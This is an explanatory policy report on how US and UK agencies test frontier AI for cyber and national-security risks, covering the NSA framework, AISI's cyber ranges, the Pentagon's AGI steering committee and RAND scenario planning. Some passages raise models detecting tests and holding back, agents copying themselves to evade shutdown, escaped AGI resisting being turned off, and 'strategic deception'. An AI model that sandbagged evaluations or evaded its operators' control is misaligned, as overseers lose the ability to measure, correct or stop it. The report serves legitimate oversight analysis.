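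The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, handles the cyber side. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to protect AI systems and work with the companies that make them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* refers to a Super Intelligence Security Center at the NSA, apparently the same body under a new name. In October 2026 the center helped CAISI write voluntary guidance on AI agents that evade their operators' controls.

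Britain has concentrated more of this work in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. The difference in organisation showed in April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through AISI. In the United States, the NSA and CAISI had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

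### The order of 2 June 2026

Mythos also led the Trump administration to write rules. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models exceed it after consulting other officials. Models above the threshold are called "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

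The government gets access to a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The public usually gets the model later still, so the government could have considerably more than a month's warning of a public release. But because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer three days and still meet the terms.

A company can refuse to hand over a model, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing one obtained another way. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers might not learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label imposes no duties for now, which limits the harm, but few companies will want to refuse the NSA after it has labeled their model dangerous.

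The order's main gap is that it defines covered frontier models by hacking ability alone, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not be covered. CAISI's agreements refer to national-security risks in general, so they could still apply to such a model, but they are also voluntary.

The deadline fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part, and Defense One pointed out that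 his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running or that anyone had submitted a model.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The report came shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3. The exemption makes little difference for Chinese models, since a voluntary American programme could hardly have made Moonshot submit Kimi K3 early. The NSA can download such a model on the day it comes out, but so can everyone else. Advance warning matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release, and the exemption gives up the chance to get it from American developers, who might have agreed to early testing.

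### Who wanted to run the tests

Agencies had been arguing for months over who should evaluate models. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed on the question. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted the process to give security more weight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought that zealous testing by anyone would slow the companies down. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, Sacks personally took his objections to the president, and Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May. Some in the industry had wanted the draft to give the government 14 days of access instead of 90.

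Between the draft and the signed order, the White House also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This was a modest gain for CAISI. Commerce has a say in designing the tests through NIST, but the order doesn't name it among those the NSA director must consult before ruling on a model. CAISI, which has done more than 40 evaluations, may therefore have no part in that decision.

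Within days of the signing, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had already made it take down the May announcement of its three new agreements, though a commercial press-release service still carries the text. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers, and some officials complained that the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd took up the reported ban in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

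In November the Associated Press found that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research. It also had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director in April within days of his arrival, and his successor had resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. CAISI still issues guidance and helps build benchmarks such as DualChem, so the ban mainly affects its findings on particular models, which had allowed people outside government to compare different companies' products.

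The NSA has the stronger technical case for testing cyber capabilities, since it employs some of the world's best hackers and can use secret knowledge of real attacks. But it also has an interest in the outcome. Defense One, citing the New York Times, says the agency has used Mythos both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may be slow to publicise what the model can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since many of their staff already have secure facilities and no financial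 stake in the companies. That would take more time, but it would keep the tests secret and give somebody else a chance to find errors.

### The British network-attack tests

AISI publishes the results of its cyber tests, so they are the best public example of how such testing works. AISI starts with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

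Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it, and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

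| Model | AISI's report | Completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 attempts | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It includes operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete this range, and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

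Cooling Tower is the closer match for a port, where an attacker would want to stop the cranes. The first version failed this test because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how it would have handled the machinery.

A success rate of 3 in 10 can also sound safer than it is. If each attempt is independent and costs the attacker nothing but computing time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

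1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The formula holds for networks like the range, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a well-run network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff, who would then block the next four. AISI says that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The gang planning to close a port would still have to get into the network and avoid notice there.

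The results probably understate the danger in one respect. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects further gains from a larger token budget, which a government or a gang with stolen computing credit could afford.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using a success rate of 80 per cent, whereas METR's main measure uses 50 per cent. It timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones. Under that cap, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

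These tests, like METR's, are now almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI is now adding active defenders and monitoring to its cyber ranges. This should make the tests harder, and it would also show whether a model can break into a defended network, which is what matters most to the owner of a real one.

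### Limits of the tests

All this testing depends on the companies' consent, and either side can withdraw. The Pentagon has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since it labelled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to relax limits on military use. The NSA obtained exceptions, but parts of it temporarily lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic over export controls. Planners who relied on that access would have lost it because of their own government's policy dispute, even though the threat had not changed.

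Private auditors may take over some of the testing. Companies that signed the White House accord on frontier models agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a company can restrict or dismiss an evaluator it has hired, and private auditors usually lack the secret knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

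Agencies have good reasons to keep test questions secret. If the questions leaked, companies could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. The case for keeping scores secret is much weaker. AISI reports how often each model succeeds and describes its ranges without revealing how to attack anything. A hospital or port operator can use that information to decide how urgently to update its systems, but it can't use a classified NSA verdict, which even the developer may never see.

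A month is also enough only to run existing tests, not to recruit volunteers for an uplift trial or build a new range after a model has completed the old one. The model may also change during that month. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and then a newer one with the same name. An agency that stopped after the first round would have told its government that no model could finish Cooling Tower.

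Some models can tell that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. This matters most when testers want to know how a model behaves, for example whether it refuses a dangerous request, because it may be more careful when it suspects a test. It matters less when testers tell the model to attack a network and count the steps it completes, though a model that held back would still get a misleadingly low score. A completed range is therefore firmer evidence than a failed one, because three completions in ten attempts prove that the model has the ability, while ten failures might mean that it lacks the skill, ran out of tokens or didn't try.

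## How the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI is set up

Forecasts and test results help a defence ministry only if someone with authority over budgets and orders acts on them. For the most advanced AI, Congress gave much of that job to the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior Pentagon officials and officers. The committee's legal basis is section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The law is more than 3,000 pages long, according to *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025).

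### Members and deadlines

The committee has two chairs, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the armed forces. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) lists eleven other members by office. Six are the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. Four are the under secretaries for acquisition, for research and engineering, for intelligence, and for the budget. The eleventh is the Pentagon's AI chief, currently Cameron Stanley.

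The committee's members can carry out their own recommendations. If they decide every command must be able to switch off its AI agents, the comptroller can look for the money, the services' deputy heads can change training, and the deputy secretary can overrule officials who object. The committee also gives Stanley regular access to the deputy secretary, to whom he no longer reports. However, his boss, Emil Michael, is also a member.

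The under secretary for policy, who oversees defence strategy, is not on the committee's list of members. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, that this official must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it. The defence secretary can add representatives of any part of the Pentagon, so he could bring in the policy office and the NSA. He cannot add CAISI, the Energy Department's nuclear specialists or the AI companies, which could only advise from outside.

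Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and required it to meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. He may add a classified annex, and nothing limits how much of the findings he can put in it. The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the findings are due.

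### The six duties

The committee forecasts how advanced AI will develop, plans the Pentagon's own use of it and prepares for its use by adversaries. With an AI agent that plans fuel deliveries for forces in the Pacific, for example, forecasters would estimate when such an agent could run the whole operation without help. Officials planning the Pentagon's own use would decide whether the agent may issue orders and who can stop it. Those preparing for adversaries would work out what the Chinese army could do with a similar agent and how to disrupt it.

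The law closely follows the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2025. The table compares the duties in the law with those in the bill.

| Duty in the law | Subject | Counterpart in Rounds's bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks | Own use | None |
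| 2. Analyse where AI models and their supporting technologies are heading | Technology forecasting | Similar, but about their "current trajectory" |
| 3. Assess how adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine may develop, including any pursuit of AGI | Adversary use | Similar, but only about AGI |
| 4. Analyse the effects of putting advanced AI into Pentagon networks | Own use | A general analysis of AGI's military implications |
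| 5. Write a strategy for adopting, governing and overseeing advanced AI | Own use | A strategy for adoption |
| 6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop counter-AI strategies | Adversary use | Similar, but only about AGI |

Three of the committee's six duties concern the Pentagon's own use of AI and two concern adversaries, so on paper it focuses more on that use than on rivals such as China.

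The policy required by Duty 1 must cover systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", but Congress did not say when a system counts as existing. If the cut-off is the day the law passed, the policy would cover better models that companies released in 2026. If it is the day somebody applies the policy, a system would stop being covered as soon as it existed, which is when the Pentagon would need the rules. The committee will presumably choose the more useful reading, but it has to state which one it is using.

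Duty 2 has the opposite problem, because it covers so much. It lists frontier models, "world models" (which learn to predict how an environment will change), agents, cognitive science, computer chips, infrastructure and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware loosely modelled on the brain. This breadth helps the Pentagon if progress comes from an unexpected direction, but it could also lead to a report that gives each technology two pages and leaves little room for the commercial models the armed forces already use.

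### What changed between the bill and the law

Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", and all five duties in his bill were about AGI. He defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific jobs. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text widened the committee's subject to "advanced" AI, kept AGI as one example, and left out his definition of it.

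Because of this omission, a committee estimate that China is five years from AGI would mean little unless the committee also said which definition it used. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explained the term with a definition from IBM, under which AI must match people "across any task". A model that failed at a single kind of task would not qualify under IBM's definition, while some existing models might qualify under Rounds's, because he required only the "potential". The broader wording does let the members plan for a dangerous model without first having to agree that it is AGI.

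The negotiators' main additions were about governing AI. Duty 1 is new. Duty 5 mentioned only "ethical and policy guardrails" in the bill, but now also includes technical ones, and these must preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. The committee must also assess whether people can override an AI system by technical or other means, and how advanced AI would affect commanders' oversight of mission command. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. This is harder with an AI agent than with a captain whose judgement the commander knows, because the agent may follow the literal order and miss its purpose.

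The forecasting duty also changed. The bill required an analysis of the "current trajectory" of AI, which the committee could have produced by surveying the latest models. The law requires a forecast over "multiple time horizons", such as two, five and ten years. It also adds the quarterly meetings.

The negotiators removed a reference to public-private partnerships and a requirement to consider "new or novel funding mechanisms", such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. With a purchase commitment, the Pentagon would promise to buy computing power from a data centre before it was built, and the builder could use that promise to borrow money. The committee now has less to do with financing the industry, but others in the Pentagon are still pursuing the idea. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the department plans to "co-invest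 in joint infrastructure projects" and to build national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts.

The committee's chairs, members, reporting deadline and end date stayed the same, as did its interest in adversaries' progress and in ways to counter their AI.

### Where loss of control would fit

None of the committee's duties specifically covers loss of control. It fits best under the Pentagon's own use of AI, since duty 1 covers risk mitigation and duty 5 covers human override. But an override only helps if the people in charge know something is wrong and the system still responds to them. If the fuel-planning agent had copied itself to another server, the copy would keep running after an officer switched off the original. The committee could address this under duty 2 by forecasting when models might be able to evade their operators, but it isn't required to.

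The committee's duties less clearly cover a system that escapes from another organization. Duty 6 concerns adversaries' use of AI. It would not cover a model that escaped from a Shanghai laboratory or a California company and spread through a shipping company's computers, because no adversary would be using it. The Pentagon might still have to defend its networks against it.

Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has taken up part of this problem. At its first meeting, on 15 October 2026, it agreed to address "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Michael leads its work on reporting and response, which includes developing ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. He is also on the steering committee, so he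 could connect the two efforts. He has little time, because the White House set up the group for 120 days. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the committee's report is due.

### How much AI may change before the report

The report is due 409 days after the law's enactment. Suppose that METR's 50 per cent time horizon doubles every four months, or about 122 days. The growth over that period is then

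2^(409/122) ≈ 2^3.4 ≈ 10

If the best model could do four-hour tasks half the time when Trump signed the law, the best model on the day of the report would manage tasks of about forty hours. Lawmakers would have written the committee's instructions with the earlier model in mind, but the later one would exist by the time Congress read the report.

This calculation extrapolates an uncertain trend. A doubling time of four months lies between METR's two estimates, 196 days and 89 days, which would give about fourfold and 24-fold growth respectively. The pace of progress could also change during the period, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a forty-hour horizon. Nor does a tenfold increase in task length mean a tenfold increase in threat.

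Even the fourfold figure affects how the committee should write the report. A sentence such as "current models cannot plan a fuel operation without supervision" may be true when a staff officer drafts it in October but false when a senator reads it in February. A conditional recommendation would stay accurate longer. The committee could write that once a model passes a specified fuel-planning test, the Pentagon should take certain precautions before connecting it to a live network. The committee would then have eleven months to check whether any model had passed, although Congress requires no second report.

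### Four meetings and no staff

Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before the report is due, depending on when it first convenes. If it met four times for two hours each, it would have eight hours in total, or 80 minutes for each of its six duties. Others would have to do most of the work between meetings, but Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget.

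Basumallik and colleagues expect that busy members might therefore delegate to subordinates with less power. A vice chief may send a two-star general, who sends a colonel, and the committee ends up with people who can describe their service's position but can't change it. Such a group can produce a report that satisfies Congress's requirement, but it will probably avoid difficult questions, such as whether the Navy should delay an AI system that the Air Force is already using, because nobody present can make the Navy agree.

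Groups of this kind can easily stop working, as another Pentagon body did. The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to an October 2026 review of the department's work on responsible AI by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the council still has no charter setting out its role or how often it must meet. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation under Michael.

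The steering committee has some protection against the same fate, since a statute sets its meeting schedule and its chairs are far more senior. However, the council's staff shortage bears directly on the committee, because Stanley's office, the Pentagon's centre of AI expertise, would be the obvious place to find people to write the report. If the office can't staff its own responsible-AI team, it may have few people to spare. Its staff may also be readier to write about adoption than about restraint, since its declared mission is to enable an "SI-First" military (reproduced in Soldier Systems, 2026).

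Basumallik and colleagues still think that the committee could be valuable as a "forcing function" that makes the Pentagon deal with a matter it would otherwise postpone. Programmes compete for the attention of Pentagon leaders, and more immediate needs usually take priority over AGI. A report to Congress changes that a little. Each member's office will want to see what the report says about it before the deputy secretary signs, so somebody in each office has to work out a position on advanced AI. That would happen even if the members themselves attended only one meeting. The Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software modernisation and autonomous systems.

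This case is reasonable for the period up to January 2027 but weaker for the rest of that year. The committee is not required to produce anything after the report, which is when someone would have to turn its findings into budgets, training and rules. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress keep up the pressure with letters, hearings and requests for briefings, and they think this later work could matter more than the report itself.

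### Whether the committee has met

According to Basumallik and colleagues, there was no public record as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a first meeting. None appears to have surfaced since. This is weak evidence that the committee hasn't met, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either step, even to lawmakers. The core members also get their seats automatically through their jobs, so there were no appointments to publicise.

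On 14 May, six weeks after the deadline for creating the committee, Stanley testified to the House Armed Services subcommittee that oversees military AI. His written statement covers the use of Maven in the campaign against Iran, seven fast-moving AI projects and the department's plans for data centres, but it doesn't mention the committee or AGI. He was there to describe what his own office had delivered, and he doesn't chair the committee, so the omission suggests that the committee is a low priority more than that it doesn't exist.

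If the committee first met late in the autumn, it could still submit a report on time, but its members would have had little chance to influence the work and would mostly be approving a draft. The meeting dates, if the published report gives them, may show whether this happened. If it doesn't give them, Congress could ask for them.

### What Congress has asked the committee to do

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has taken the most visible interest. On 3 March 2026 he wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, about what Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called a "nascent" committee. The letter, which appears in full in Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), suggests six areas of study:

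- how advanced China's frontier AI is, who is building it, and how well the United States can predict the next Chinese model before its release;
- how Chinese scientists and officials think about the future of AI, including AGI;
- whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China were close to this;
- how the leading Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones;
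- how China might sabotage or manipulate the development of American models;
- how to detect AI that China develops or uses in secret data centres, for example from its use of power, cooling equipment and chips.

These are more specific than the duties in the law, so they are easier to assign and check. For example, an analyst could estimate the capabilities of a Chinese company's next model, wait for its release, and see how wrong the estimate was. Repeating this a few times would show how far to trust the Pentagon's view of the gap between the United States and China.

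All six areas concern China, though, and none deals with the Pentagon's own use of AI. Only the third, which AI researchers call recursive improvement, involves a danger that could arise without any hostile act, and Banks presents it mainly as a way for one side to gain a lead. Half the committee's statutory duties are about governing the Pentagon's own systems, but if members of Congress ask only about China, an overworked staff will probably answer those questions first.

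Banks also proposed that the committee set "clear intelligence requirements", which are formal questions used to tell intelligence agencies what to collect. A committee without staff can ask agencies with satellites and linguists to watch Chinese data centres, which it can't do itself. The deputy secretary and the under secretary for intelligence are well placed to make that request. This may be the easiest way for the committee to have an effect before its report is ready.

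Senator Jim Banks requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days, by 2 May. No public account shows whether the Pentagon gave one, which is normal for such briefings. He sent his later letters on the subject to other people. In May he wrote to five senior civilian officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, about risks that Claude Mythos Preview had raised, according to his *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that in June he urged the administration to consider AI that improves itself without human help in any voluntary testing of frontier models. By then the administration was setting up its own testing scheme, and the officials running it could act sooner than a committee whose report was months away.

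Congress can do more than send letters to put pressure on the Pentagon. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), lawmakers worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexibility they gave it in recent years. The Senate's version of the next defence bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Section 1535 has no such penalty for a late or empty report.

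### The team that assesses models

The steering committee deals with future AI, while section 1533 of the same law creates a team to assess the models the Pentagon uses now. Stanley leads this team, which includes information and AI officers from the services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in each region). AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a standard framework covering performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles. It also requires procedures for relying on other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could use CAISI's results instead of repeating its tests.

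The two groups need each other's work. The committee has to write a policy on evaluating advanced systems, and the team has to develop the method for evaluating them. Their deadlines don't fit together well.

| Date | Steering committee | Model-assessment team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Pentagon must have created it | |
| 1 June 2026 | | Pentagon must have created it |
| 31 January 2027 | Report due | |
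| 1 June 2027 | | Assessment framework due |
| 31 December 2027 | Expires | |
| 1 January 2028 | | First assessments of major systems due |
| 31 December 2030 | | Expires |

The committee must report four months before the framework is due, and it expires the day before the deadline for the first assessments, so its members may never see a result from the method their policy depends on. The team could share drafts with the committee, and Stanley belongs to both groups, but the law doesn't require the team to share them.

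Basumallik and colleagues criticise the team's schedule as too long, since companies release new frontier models many times a year. If the doubling time is four months, there would be about six doublings in the 744 days between the law's enactment and the assessment deadline. They also find some key terms vague. For example, Congress told the team to set assessment levels according to "use case-based risk" without saying what makes a use risky.

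The Pentagon must assess "major" systems, but the definition of "major" leaves a more serious gap. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports operations or other department functions, and a failure of the information system it affects would do serious harm. An agent that forty specialists use to break into foreign networks would not count, however dangerous it was, while a human-resources assistant with 600 users could. Systems used solely for research and testing are also exempt. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exceptions may cover some of the most powerful systems, and it is unclear what standard the Pentagon would apply to them.

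Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each stage, including the creation of the team. Section 1535 has no such requirement for the steering committee. If it did, lawmakers would know whether the steering committee had met.

### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more ambitious measure for the 2027 NDAA. His text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's AI chief. The initiative has no end date, so it would outlast the steering committee.

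Harrigan restored a definition of AGI and made it more concrete than Rounds's. AGI would mean AI that matches or exceeds human *experts* across a wide variety of domains, including cyber attack, persuasion, research, self-improvement, and work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Testers already measure some of these, which makes the definition easier to apply, although the number of domains required is unspecified. The Pentagon would also have to define tiers of AGI, so officials could respond to partial advances before any model met the whole definition.

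The initiative would run war games on crises involving AGI and then write response plans, which would cover how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large data centres. It would also look for gaps in the department's legal powers and staffing. For example, if a game showed that only a data centre's owner could shut down a dangerous model quickly, the Pentagon would have to find out before a real emergency whether it had the authority to ask for this and whom to call.

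Officials would also have much more far-reaching tasks, including studying whether the Pentagon should run its own secret AGI project and planning how to protect model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. Officials could draw on the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets to limit the spread of dangerous systems. A dedicated group of analysts would monitor China and other adversaries and write classified assessments at least once a year.

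The amendment covers loss of control more fully than section 1535 does. Its scenarios need not involve an enemy, and its list of capabilities to watch includes "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". To address the shortage of expertise, it would require at least half the initiative's technical staff to have a graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend periods of at least 90 days at AI companies. However, all of this work would go to the same office that had filled three of ten responsible-AI posts, and the amendment does not specify how much funding it would receive.

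Supporters of AGI planning had proposed smaller measures in the Senate. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals from a group that supports veterans in Congress, includes two on AGI. One would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. The other would make the AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

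It is unclear whether the House ever voted on Harrigan's amendment. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June, before he submitted the amendment. That version included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The corresponding Senate committee concentrated on autonomous weapons and human judgement, Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In July, Basumallik and colleagues wrote about both committees' versions and mentioned provisions on adversaries' AI, but none that would set up an AGI initiative.

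The 2027 bill then slowed in the Senate. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still had only the Senate committee's text to compare with it. Negotiators can add or remove provisions when they merge the two versions, as they did with Rounds's bill in 2025. Unless they adopt some form of AGI planning or extend section 1535, the Pentagon's only statutory body for the subject will expire at the end of 2027.

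## How scenarios and war games are used to plan for advanced AI

Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon run war games on AGI crises before writing plans for them. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has run such games since at least spring 2025, and serving officials have taken part.

In a scenario exercise, the organisers ask players what they would do if a particular future had arrived, rather than forecasting which future will arrive and when. Suppose the Pentagon must decide whether AI agents should run its fuel deliveries in the Pacific. Planners could test the decision in a future where AI progress stalls, one where China has better agents, and one where the agents stop obeying orders. If having officers who can still plan deliveries by hand helps in all three, the Pentagon can start training them without knowing which future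 is coming. Giving the agents full control might work well in the second future but be disastrous in the third, so planners would want a reliable test for disobedience before agreeing to it.

Scenario planning only works if planners take several futures seriously. In mid-2025, RAND described eight futures that AGI might bring. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain strength. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a workshop along similar lines that spring. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI within five years.

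The widely read *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises but tells one detailed story with two endings, set around the year its authors then thought most likely. Their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought the events would probably take longer than in the story.

### RAND's five problems

Planners still have to choose which futures to rehearse. Jim Mitre, who heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, offered a Senate subcommittee a list in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 per cent. Four months later, the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, introduced the bill behind the Pentagon's steering committee.

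His first problem is the "wonder weapon", which would give one side a sudden and decisive advantage. One example is a cyberattack that exploits so many holes in an enemy's defences that the enemy can't strike back. Planners can assume that such an attack has succeeded and ask which of their forces would still receive orders.

"Systemic shifts" in power would come more slowly. Mitre mentions the contest between hiders and finders. If AI could locate submarines by sifting sonar data, a navy that relies on hiding would suffer more than one that relies on numbers. He adds that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. A ten-year budget study suits these gradual shifts better than a crisis game, because ministers would not have to respond at any single moment.

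Third, AGI might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction by acting as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it. Planners therefore have to consider what the amateur would do after consulting the chatbot, including buying materials and doing the laboratory work, and where the police could still intervene.

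The fourth problem is an artificial entity that acts on its own, such as an AGI that escapes onto the internet and resists being turned off. Most crisis plans are designed for conflicts with states, which have something to lose. With an escaped AGI, planners would have nobody to threaten and perhaps nobody to negotiate with.

The last is instability. A country might attack because it believes a rival is about to gain AGI, even if the rival is years away, so planners have to consider each side's beliefs as well as its technology. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned with RAND, discusses whether the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous.

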